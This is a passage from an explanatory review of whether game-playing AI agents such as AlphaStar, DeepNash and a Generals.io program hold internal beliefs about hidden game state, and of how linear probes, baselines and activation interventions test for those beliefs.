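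Synnaeve and colleagues then gave the predictions to a rule-based program that normally won 61% of its games. When the program used the 5-second predictions to decide what to build, it won 66%, the same as with the true numbers. With 1,820 games per version, this gain is about three standard errors. When the program used the predictions to position its army, it never won more than 61%, and the 30-second predictions reduced its win rate to 50%. They explain that the predictions kept changing, so the army attacked after a low estimate and retreated after a high one. Even the true positions lowered the win rate to 57%, probably because the developers had tuned the program's rules to work without them.

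### How AlphaStar responded to what it had seen

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an early version beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Silver said afterwards that many agents from this training changed their mix of units significantly depending on what they observed. But after watching replays of all ten games, TLO and MaNa concluded that AlphaStar's choice of units was a weakness. Neither side published counts of how often AlphaStar scouted or what it did next.

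MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new version of AlphaStar, which had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. He repeatedly flew a transport with powerful ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and away again. Each time, AlphaStar marched its army home, and it never built the aircraft that could have shot the transport down. The network may have forgotten the transport as soon as it left, or it may have remembered it but never learned a better response.

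Liu, who had reproduced AlphaStar on a small scale, studied 90 replays of the final version's games on the online ladder and found similar failures. In one game, AlphaStar attacked an opponent defended by Lurkers, which burrow underground and attack while invisible. Its army advanced and retreated under fire for several minutes. Any experienced human would have deduced that invisible units were responsible, but AlphaStar never built a detector, although it could have.

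Liu concludes that AlphaStar lacks reasoning. The game shows that it didn't respond properly, but a network can contain the information that Lurkers are present without having learned to build a detector. AlphaStar may not even have needed to infer that they were there. Vinyals and colleagues state that cloaked enemy units within the camera's view appear in its list, though without most of their properties, and this may also have applied to the Lurkers. In one of the early games against TLO, however, AlphaStar built far more detectors than it needed, which looks more like a habit than a response to something it had seen.

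In another game that Liu describes, a human secretly built defensive cannons next to AlphaStar's base and advanced them towards it. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual form of this attack by sending its workers to destroy the buildings. This time the human placed the buildings in a narrow space, which split the workers up, and a cannon survived. AlphaStar had seen the threat but responded to it badly.

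Liu also found that AlphaStar built a second base and then attacked with units called Ravagers in 93.3% of its games as the Zerg race, or 28 games if it played the 30 that Vinyals and colleagues report. AlphaStar apparently didn't change its overall strategy much in response to scouting, at least as Zerg. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because scouting matters less when a plan does well against everything. Liu's examples are also mostly of AlphaStar's mistakes, but it won 18 of those 30 games against some of the best players in Europe.

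Vinyals said the agents sometimes cancelled a building after the opponent had scouted it, but that it was hard to know why. If the scouting prompted the cancellation, the decision depended on what the opponent knew, as DeepNash's bluffs did, rather than on what the opponent was hiding.

### Responses copied from humans

AlphaStar's use of human games in training makes its apparent responses even harder to interpret. During training, it often received a summary, which Vinyals and colleagues call z, of what a human player had built in one game. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, and every type of unit and building the player had during the game. For part of the training, AlphaStar earned extra reward for following z.

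If the human in that game built detectors after scouting a Dark Shrine, the summary includes the detectors but not the reason for them. An agent that follows the summary will build detectors too, perhaps at the right time, without using anything its own scouts have seen. In effect, z can lead the agent to act on a conclusion that a human drew about a different opponent.

The developers switched z off for the ladder games, so AlphaStar wasn't following a particular human's plan in the replays that Liu studied. But its starting policy came from imitating humans, and later training penalised it for moving too far from that policy, so it could still have copied a common habit, such as building a detector at a certain time whatever the opponent does. In tests on one map, an agent trained without human data was rated 149 Elo, compared with 1,400 for one that used human games for its starting policy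 and the penalty, and 1,540 for one that also used z.

As with DeepNash, the way to tell a habit from a response is to change only what a scout saw a minute earlier and keep everything else the same, including z. Vinyals and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Generals.io: superhuman play without an LSTM

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that a real-time strategy program can beat the best humans without a recurrent memory. Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft, played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base called a general, captures territory to produce more soldiers, and wins by capturing the enemy general. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total number of soldiers and cells.

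The program keeps a record of the past outside the network and supplies it as input at every turn, much as Ataraxos does:

- Some grids permanently mark the cells the player has seen, the cells where enemies have appeared, and the generals, castles and mountains found so far.
- One grid shows the last enemy army seen on each cell, and another shows how long ago that was.
- Other grids show how the visible armies changed over the last seven turns.
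- Two lists contain the opponent's total soldiers and total cells for each of the last 512 turns.

These totals reveal a lot about what happens in the fog. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 soldiers, but the castle then produces extra ones. If the opponent's total suddenly falls by 45 when no battle is in sight, and then grows faster than before, the opponent has almost certainly taken a castle. The network can learn to make this deduction from public information because the lists keep the evidence available for hundreds of turns.

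Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using only self-play and a reward for winning. In two months on the game's public ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. Including a few later games, it beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won all 13 games against Human.exe, a rule-based program that explicitly tracks armies in the fog and works out where the enemy general could be. The two programs differ in so many ways that this result is weak evidence about the value of explicit tracking.

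The agent's critic uses the same inputs as its policy, with no view of the opponent's side. So superhuman play in this kind of game doesn't require a critic that sees both sides, however much one helped AlphaStar.

Straka and colleagues tested several parts of their method, but not the memory. After the early stages of training, playing with a running average of the network's recent weights instead of the latest ones gained 65 Elo points on average. Training only on the moves whose results differed most from the critic's predictions gained 150 to 250 points in 24 hours, because each round of training took less time. Extra rewards for gaining soldiers and territory gave an advantage of about 150 points at first, which shrank to 90 as training continued.

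They also looked inside the network for signs that it was tracking the hidden general. The network divides the map into 64 patches and has 56 attention heads, which determine how much it draws on each patch. Over 2,048 self-play games, on turns after the players had met but before the enemy general was visible, the patch that got the most attention from one of these heads contained the general 32% of the time and was within one patch of it 79% of the time. Random guesses would score 1.6% and 12%.

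But random guessing is too easy a comparison. The rules place the generals at least 17 steps apart, and a player can rule out any cell already seen. Territory spreads outwards from each general, so the first enemy cells to appear are a good guide to where the enemy general is. A program that used only these facts would do much better than chance, but Straka and colleagues don't report how much better. In one game, the head's attention narrowed to a single area although no new enemies had appeared. They suggest that a closer general would already have led to an attack. If the head relied on the absence of an attack, that would be behavioural inference. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the head affects the agent's moves.

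## How to tell whether a network represents a belief

DeepNash, AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent have no component that outputs a belief, yet all three play well in games where much of the state is hidden. They may have learned to represent a belief internally, but playing well doesn't prove it, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network. They have developed methods for this mostly on small problems, where they can calculate the correct belief and compare it with those numbers.

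### The argument from skill

The argument has three steps:

1. The agent plays well in a game with a hidden state.
2. In such a game, the best action depends on how likely each hidden state is.
3. An agent that reliably finds good actions must therefore contain those probabilities.

Match results can establish the first step. The second step is often true, but not when the second player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet, because calling at a fixed rate is enough there.

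The third step fails more often, because an agent only needs to make distinctions that change its action. In the earlier Stratego example, where a hidden piece has approached the General, running away and standing still are equally good if the piece has a 25% chance of being the Marshal. For this decision, the network only needs to distinguish probabilities above 25% from those below it, since 26% and 99% call for the same move.

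Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this point. An agent bets on whether various events will happen, and always bets on the more likely outcome. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is the same for every event, although some of the probabilities differ. Even perfect betting doesn't reveal the probabilities, because the agent makes the same bet whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance of happening.

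An experimenter can learn more from an agent's choices by varying the odds. Suppose the agent can either bet on an event or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The experimenter repeats the offer with tickets at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. An agent that gives the event a 44% chance will prefer it to four of the ten tickets, which suggests a probability of about 40%. The estimate improves with more tickets. Nayebi proves that its mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where K is the number of tickets and δ is the agent's average *regret*, the share of achievable success that it misses.

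Stakes also vary in real games. If losing the General meant losing the whole game (−1 instead of −0.5), the point of indifference would fall from 25% to about 14%. A network that plays well in many positions therefore needs finer distinctions than any one decision requires, but only as fine as those positions together require.

### When a memory must carry the belief

There is a respectable theory behind the argument from skill, but it concerns a single agent in a world with fixed rules. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(o′ | s′) the probability of observing o′ there. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating a belief b:

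new b(s′) = O(o′ | s′) × [sum over s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] / (the same product summed over every s′).

In such a world, the belief is a *sufficient statistic*, which means an agent that has it can't make better choices by also looking at the history. This is because future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the current state, and the belief already contains everything the past reveals about that state.

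This shows that a belief is enough, but not that an agent needs one. Showing that requires an agent that faces many tasks. Suppose that one history makes it 30% likely that a treasure is in the left-hand room, another makes it 60% likely, and the agent's memory ends up the same after both. If a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 when the treasure is on the left, the agent should refuse it after the first history and buy it after the second. With identical memories it must act the same way both times, so it makes at least one mistake. Any two different beliefs disagree about the probability of some state, and some ticket price falls between the two probabilities. A memory that supports optimal action in every possible task must therefore contain the whole belief.

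Nayebi calculates how much worse an agent does when it confuses two histories. If an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after the other, an agent with the same memory of both will win half its bets on average, whatever it does. If it could tell them apart, it would win 75%, so it misses a third of the wins it could have had. An agent with low average regret can't often confuse histories like these, but the result covers only distinctions that the tasks test.

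Even a very large family of tasks may test few distinctions. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) studies choices between two actions that each lead to an uncertain point on a plane, where the cost is the squared distance from a goal. If the two outcomes are Y₁ and Y₂ and the goal is g, the difference in expected cost is

E|Y₁ − g|² − E|Y₂ − g|² = E|Y₁|² − E|Y₂|² − 2g · (E Y₁ − E Y₂).

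The belief affects this difference through only three numbers: the difference between the mean squared lengths and the two coordinates of the difference between the means. An agent that stores these three numbers can choose correctly for every goal on the plane, even if the full belief has thousands of entries.

Theorems proving that capable agents must contain world models don't show that those agents have beliefs about the current hidden state. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to environments with hidden states. The model in these theorems consists of transition probabilities, which describe how the environment works, not what state it is in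 now. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, so the agent can reach its goal without ever knowing which state it is in. Cifuentes adds that an agent whose goals concerned only its observations might not need to know the environment at all.

Game-playing agents usually train only to win. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares what different training methods require of an agent's memory. The most demanding kind of memory can predict future observations, as a belief can. It can also predict rewards, but the reverse need not hold. Ordinary training of a recurrent network from rewards requires only a less demanding kind of memory, which can be the same for two histories if every action has the same expected return after both, however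 much the beliefs differ.

Whether a particular network goes beyond this minimum is therefore an empirical question.

### Fitting a linear probe

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen fact out of a network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. The usual choice is linear. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write it as

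b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations at some point in the network, b is the belief, and W and c are a table and a list of numbers that the researcher fits. For a game-playing agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent plays many games. At each decision, the researcher records its activations and, from the simulator, the true hidden state.
2. The researcher sets some complete games aside for testing.
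3. On the remaining games, the researcher fits W and c. If the exact belief is available, they minimise the squared error between Wa + c and b. If only the true state is available, they turn Wa + c into probabilities and penalise −log of the probability given to the truth, as in the training of Ataraxos's belief network.
4. The researcher scores the probe on the games set aside. The agent's own weights never change.

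A common score for a probe is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the average value.

Step 2 matters because a Stratego opponent's setup is the same throughout a game. If positions from one game appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could identify the game and output its memorised setup. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly puts all occurrences of a given state in either the 80% used for training or the 20% used for testing.

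Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough probe could calculate a belief from any faithful record of the game, even if the network had not. But a simple probe can miss information that the network represents in a complicated form. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when the language model Llama 3.2 was given samples from a distribution, it represented that distribution in a way that linear methods may not capture. A linear probe's failure to find a belief is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

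### A probe that only counts cards

A successful probe can also mislead. For example, a game might have ten cards, five high and five low. The player and the opponent each receive one private card, seven cards lie face up, and the last stays out of play. The opponent then bets or checks. A researcher trains a probe to predict whether the opponent's card is high.

The player sees eight cards, which leaves two unseen. In 4/9 of deals the unseen cards are both high or both low, so the player can deduce which kind the opponent holds. In the other 5/9 there is one of each, and counting cards gives a 50% chance. Counting alone is right in

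4/9 + 5/9 × 1/2 = 72% of deals.

A linear probe can easily do this counting, because the probability that the opponent's card is high is 2.5 − 0.5*n* when the player sees *n* high cards. A probe on a network that ignores every bet and only passes on the cards it sees would therefore score 72%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Someone who compared that score only with guessing might wrongly conclude that the network infers the opponent's card from the betting.

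Now suppose the opponent bets with 80% of high cards and 20% of low ones. In the mixed deals, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance of a high card after a bet and 20% after a check, so a player with the exact belief would be right in 80% of those deals and 89% of all deals.

| Source of the guess | Correct, all deals | Correct, mixed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 50% | 50% |
| Counting cards | 72% | 50% |
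| Probe on a network that ignores bets | 72% | 50% |
| Probe on the raw input, including the bet | 89% | 80% |
| Exact belief | 89% | 80% |

Counting cards gives the *public-information baseline* here, the best guess by deduction alone. A probe has to beat this baseline to show that the network infers anything from players' behaviour. The last column gives a cleaner comparison because it includes only deals where deduction doesn't help.

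The fourth row shows that beating this baseline is still not enough. The researcher trains the probe on the true cards, so the probe itself can learn that a bet suggests a high card. It gets 89% from the raw input alone. A network with random weights could give the same result if its activations preserved the cards and the bet. A probe on the trained network must therefore beat the same probe on both the raw input and an untrained copy of the network.

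In this small game, a probe on the network's activations can't outperform a probe on the raw input, because the raw input already reaches the maximum. An informative test needs an inference that the probe can't easily compute from the raw input, such as one that combines several earlier bets in a complicated way. For a recurrent network, the test could also use evidence that has disappeared from the current input and survives only in the network's memory.

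The exact belief in the last row, calculated from the opponent's real policy, gives the highest score that a probe without access to hidden information can reach on average. A higher score on enough new games suggests that hidden information has leaked into the input. This limit also helps in judging a modest score. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text with a hidden variable that has eight possible values. A probe identified the right value 57.7% of the time, while a perfect observer would be right only 76.2% of the time.

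The same experiment shows why researchers should score a probe's probabilities as well as its guesses. A probe on a control model also guessed the hidden value better than chance, although its R² against the exact belief was low. A probe can often pick the most likely state without giving the right probability for each state.

### Changing the belief inside the network

Even a probe that passes all these comparisons shows only that the information is present in the activations. A researcher can test whether the network uses that information by changing it. To change the decoded belief from b to b′, the researcher adds to the activations the smallest Δ for which WΔ = b′ − b, then lets the network choose its move.

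The result is most convincing when the researcher predicts it in advance. For the threatened General, raising the decoded probability of the Marshal from 10% to 40% should make the network more likely to run, because the probability crosses the 25% threshold. Raising it from 40% to 70% should make little difference, as should a change of the same size in an unrelated direction.

The change may instead have pushed the network directly towards "run", without altering a belief. A real belief about the Marshal should also affect other decisions, such as where to send the Spy, so the same change should alter those moves sensibly too. If the change has no effect, the network may not use the information, or the researcher may have changed one copy of it while the network used another.

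### Recurrent networks with a known belief

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with perfect Bayesian agents on 14 small tasks. In ten, the network predicted the next observation from an unknown source. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and then the unknown quantities changed. For machines that either pay or don't, a perfect agent needs to remember only how many times each one has paid and not paid.

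After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the perfect agents. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same history, trained a small network to translate one memory into the other, and checked whether the translated memory produced the same outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the perfect agent worked well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the LSTM kept details it didn't need. A perfect agent has the same memory after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter, but the LSTM may store the two sequences differently.

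On the slot machines in Mikulik and colleagues' study, a translator could often match an untrained network's memory to the perfect agent's about as closely as it could match a trained network's. The researchers suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own distinct pattern, from which a good translator can recover the counts. For those tasks, a close match isn't evidence that the network had learned to track the counts.

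Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards, which makes their experiment closer to game playing. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor 50 steps long and must turn up or down at the end to find a treasure. Only its first observation shows which way to turn. In another task, the agent climbs a mountain guided only by a noisy reading of its altitude. The researchers trained five kinds of recurrent network and, during training, estimated the *mutual information* between each network's memory and the exact belief, which is the number of bits of information each provides about the other.

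The information rose as the agents improved. The 50-step corridor has 102 equally likely combinations of position and treasure location, so a perfect memory would contain log₂ 102 = 6.7 bits about them. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82 in this corridor and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four environments.

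In the basic corridor, the correct belief is always certain, so these agents only had to remember where they were. The results from the mountain, and from a corridor where moves sometimes went in a random direction, are better evidence that recurrent networks can track uncertainty.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden variables that were irrelevant to the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the networks' information about the relevant variables rose and their information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agents had found the best policy. This fits the theory that training preserves the distinctions that matter for reward and discards the others.

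These agents could also benefit from storing more information than they needed to choose actions. They learned by predicting future reward, which shrinks by 2% for every step before the treasure. A correct prediction depends on the agent's exact position in the corridor, even though the best action is the same throughout. DeepNash also learns to predict the result of the game, so its network too may need distinctions that no single move would reveal.

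However, mutual information shows only that the belief could in principle be recovered from the memory. It doesn't show that the rest of the network reads the belief, or could easily do so.

### Belief geometry in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden process. One of their examples repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the next digit is the random one, because no other position in the pattern could have produced that pair. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell whether the next digit is the 0 or the 1 of the pattern. Both give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but their beliefs differ, because the first is certain that the digit after next will be 0, while the second gives this a 25% chance.

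The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe on 64 activations reproduced the fractal, even when fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. The error was larger earlier in training. The pattern collapsed to a point when the beliefs were shuffled so that each set of activations had the wrong label, so the fractal wasn't just an artifact of fitting the probe.

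In that process, however, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that stored only its next prediction would give the same probe result. Shai and colleagues therefore tested a second process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the network's representations of different beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between the next predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions. Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to find these distinctions, because the final layer had lost some of them.

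*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains some departures from the ideal Bayesian geometry. A transformer combines information from earlier symbols through attention, which limits how it can update a belief, so its internal geometry is a modified version of the Bayesian one.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in six ordinary language models that had not trained on such processes. Each model received sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes and first had to infer the kind of process from the sequence. Linear probes then recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

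In this study, probes also did surprisingly well on several kinds of baseline sequence, in which each letter depended on the previous letter or on nothing at all, so a high R² by itself meant little. For most processes, the real sequences still gave a higher score. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also predicted the belief better than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

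Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, and were sometimes as accurate as an unaltered model's. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Changes in the last third of the layers worked best, while later layers often undid changes made in early layers. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. But the belief includes the information needed for the next prediction, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this information alone could explain the effect. They also chose processes the models could predict well.

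### Several agents, and an opponent who adapts

In a game, the process behind the observations is another player. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation by training transformers on the actions of two simple agents that respond to each other. If an observer sees every action and the agents' hidden states start out independent, the exact belief can always be split into one belief about each agent, much like the separate ranges in a poker program. The transformer learned this separation. Linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, and replacing the network's belief about one agent moved its predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new ones. This intervention worked less well for some other pairs of agents.

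For five agents of the kind tested, separate beliefs need only 40 numbers, while a joint belief needs 59,048. But this advantage can disappear when some actions are hidden. In one experiment, the exact belief needed 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden, because the observer then had to consider combinations of the two agents' states. The transformers' representations also grew. A probe for a game like StarCraft, where many of the opponent's actions are hidden, may therefore miss much of the belief if it tests for each hidden fact separately.

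These agents followed fixed rules, whereas a human opponent can change strategy in response to the player. This makes the ceiling harder to calculate. If researchers have a program's policy, they can calculate the exact belief about it, at least in a small game, but nobody has a formula for a person's policy. The network may also have trained against a different opponent from the one in the test. In the Stratego example, the approaching piece was the Marshal 44% of the time against one opponent and 14% against a frequent bluffer. A probe fitted on games against the bluffer could learn to output 14%, even if the network had trained only against the first opponent and played as if the probability were 44%.

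A network that trains against both kinds of opponent benefits from telling them apart, because the General's better move depends on which one it faces. If it meets both equally often, using the same rule against both loses about 0.03 per decision compared with knowing which opponent it faces. Nayebi proves a similar result for changing conditions in general. When the conditions clearly call for different choices, low regret requires a memory that distinguishes them. The result does not guarantee such a memory in a network that has met only one kind of opponent.

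The single-agent results showing that a belief is sufficient also apply only when the opponent's policy is fixed, because the opponent can then be treated as part of the environment. If the opponent adapts to exploit weaknesses, a player may need information that isn't in the belief, such as the sale prices in the coin-toss game or the values that DeepStack stores.

Finally, a good opponent tries to reveal less through its actions. If the opponent in the ten-card game bets equally often with high and low cards, the best possible accuracy falls from 89% to 72%, the same as counting cards achieves. No probe could then detect inference from behaviour, however capable the network. A researcher could test the network against an opponent whose bets reveal more, but training only against the balanced opponent would not have rewarded it for learning what those bets meant.

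## What probes of game-playing agents have found

Researchers don't need a probe to read the ranges in Pluribus, the values in DeepStack or the predictions of Ataraxos's belief network, because they can print them directly. Probes are useful for agents like DeepNash and AlphaStar, where any belief about hidden pieces or units would have to be in the activations of the network that chooses moves.

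Nobody appears to have published a study that probes either program for beliefs about hidden pieces or units. A probe needs a working copy of the trained network, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have released AlphaStar's. Replays of AlphaStar's ladder games are public, but they record moves, not the network's activations. Synnaeve and colleagues' defogger shows how much a network can infer about hidden StarCraft units, but not how much AlphaStar inferred.

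The available evidence therefore comes from other agents, most of them in simpler games.

### Memory of things out of view

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Each team of two players tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. A player who is hit by an opponent while carrying a flag drops it, and the flag is then "stray" until someone touches it. The map is different in every game, and an agent sees only what is on its own screen, so most of the map is out of view at any moment. The agent's memory consists of two LSTMs, one updated less often than the other, and a separate store that it can read and write.

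The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts. They then trained a linear probe for each fact on 4.5 million situations and tested it on separate games.

The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the fact is true than to one when it is false. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The probe for whether both flags were stray had an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained only against copies of itself.

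A stray flag is often out of sight, but the game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so the agent could have read at least part of the answer there rather than inferring it. Jaderberg and colleagues examined which pixels most affected a single neuron that responded when an opponent held a flag. The neuron was at first sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, then to the on-screen display once that opponent had lost the flag and the flag was back at its base.

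The probes also showed the order in which the agent learned about the game. It learned first about its own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Information about hitting opponents and about the teammate's situation came later. After 45,000 training games, some facts were readable only from many neurons together. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was enough for some of them, including whether the teammate was holding the flag. (The researchers required such a neuron to be right at least 97% of the time. This is a weak test for rare facts, because a neuron that never responds is right 97% of the time about a fact that is true 3% of the time.)

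The agent's reads from its separate store are better evidence of memory. On indoor maps, once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories formed there. Since every map is new, the agent can't have learned these locations in training.

Jaderberg and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained copy of the network, a control that most later studies lack. But they didn't change the decoded facts inside the network to see whether the agent would play differently. The results they highlight also don't require behavioural inference, because an agent could know all of these facts by seeing them, remembering them or reading the display. Even the questions about the future extended only 20 frames ahead, which is 1.3 seconds at the agent's rate of 15 observations per second.

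### Predicting what other players will do

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked much further ahead. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base and can't see enemies who are far from their own units and buildings. An LSTM controlled each character. The researchers trained small networks, which they call decoders, to predict future events from the LSTM's memory:

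- the agent's team destroying an enemy building
- the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings
- the character reaching a particular part of the map
- kills, deaths and income

For an event T steps in the future, the decoder's target was

(1 − 1/900)^T.

The target is close to 1 just before the event and close to 0 if the event is far off or never happens. With a step every 0.13 seconds, the target one minute before the event is about 0.6. The training data came in 34-second pieces, so the decoder often had to learn about events beyond the end of a piece. The researchers therefore used the decoder's own prediction at the end of each piece as a stand-in for what happened next.

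The decoders provided evidence that the team planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later.

This is information about the agent's own plans. None of the targets was a fact hidden at the time of the prediction, such as the position of an unseen enemy. The predictions of enemy attacks come closest, because those attacks depend on enemy intentions and often on enemies out of sight. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, after 56,000 versions of the agent, whereas predictions of the team's own attacks stopped improving after about 10,000.

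An agent that was gradually learning to read its opponents would produce this pattern. But Raiman and colleagues didn't test how well a decoder could predict the attacks from the visible state of the game alone, which can contain strong hints, such as an enemy standing next to a damaged tower. The decoders also had several layers, so they could have computed some of the predictions from information that the LSTM only stored.

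*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) compared a network's activations with its raw input. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. Each agent could see where the others were but not where they were going, and had no memory. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict where each of the other agents would finish.

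The probe was right 50% to 70% of the time on the network's first layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate on the raw input and on the second layer. So the first layer had turned the positions into a form that made the destinations easier for a linear probe to read.

The network may not have learned to do this, however. An agent often goes to the nearest landmark, and a linear probe can't compute which landmark is nearest from raw coordinates. A layer of random nonlinear units might make that easier, so the probe might also have done better on an untrained network than on the raw input. Matiisen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

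Their study also shows that fixed habits can inflate a probe's score. With the usual training method, the agents settled into a routine in which one took the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. A probe could predict this agent's choice almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore shuffled the agents' order in every training episode before measuring the results above.

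The routine also showed that agents trained in the usual way responded little to each other. Matiisen and colleagues paired one of these agents with two scripted agents that went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The agent that preferred the third landmark succeeded in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in only 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two.

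A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes an experiment in which two agents start at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid. Each receives an instruction, hidden from the other, to reach the top through the left, centre or right corridor. They lose points if they collide. At the start, a linear probe on one agent's recurrent memory predicted the other's corridor about as well as guessing, with an F1 score of 0.344. After five steps, the score was 0.903.

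Only the partner's movements could have revealed its goal, but the probe rather than the agent may have performed the behavioural inference. The grid is only seven rows high, and after five steps the partner may already have been in its corridor or just in front of it. If so, a network that recorded only the partner's current position would give the probe most of the information it needed. The author didn't run a probe on the raw input, which would have shown how much the position alone revealed. The author also notes that both agents used the same network, so the decoded goal could be a side effect of the shared weights.

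### Cards in the opponent's hand

The strongest claim about an opponent's hidden state comes from *IRumAI*, in which Mohan (2026) trained an agent to play two-player Indian Rummy and concluded that it had learned to model the opponent's hand.

Each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange all of them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either an unseen card from the deck or the top card of the face-up discard pile, then discards one card. When a player takes a card from the discard pile, the opponent knows which card it was.

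The agent has no memory, but its input contains a record of the game. For each of the 52 cards, ten yes-or-no entries show facts such as whether the agent holds the card, whether the opponent has discarded it, and whether the opponent has ever picked it up from the discard pile. The network reduces this record and seven other numbers to 256 activations, which it uses to choose its action.

Mohan recorded these activations and the opponent's true hand in 6,000 games against three rule-based programs. A linear probe then scored how likely each card was to be in the opponent's hand. Mohan kept each game entirely in either the training data or the test data. The probe was compared with card counting, which gave equal probability to every card that wasn't in the agent's hand or the discards. In the table below, top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's cards that are among the 13 highest-scoring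 cards.

| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe found 6.1 of the opponent's 13 cards on average, and card counting found 4.8. Mohan attributes the difference to what the network had learned from the opponent's pick-ups and discards.

But those two kinds of evidence are very different. If the opponent picks up the seven of hearts and hasn't discarded it, the opponent certainly has it. A public-information baseline should include this deduction, but Mohan's baseline, as described, gives a card that has left the discard pile the same probability as any card nobody has seen.

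How much would it matter? Card counting's 37.3% recall is what one would expect if about 35 cards were unaccounted for, since 13/35 is 37%. Suppose the opponent still holds *k* cards that it picked up in public. A player who deduces this can name those *k* cards and choose the other 13 − *k* at random from the 35 − *k* that remain. The expected number of correct cards is

*k* + (13 − *k*)² / (35 − *k*).

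The same assumptions give an approximate AUC.

| Public pick-ups still in the opponent's hand | Top-13 recall by deduction | AUC by deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.78 |

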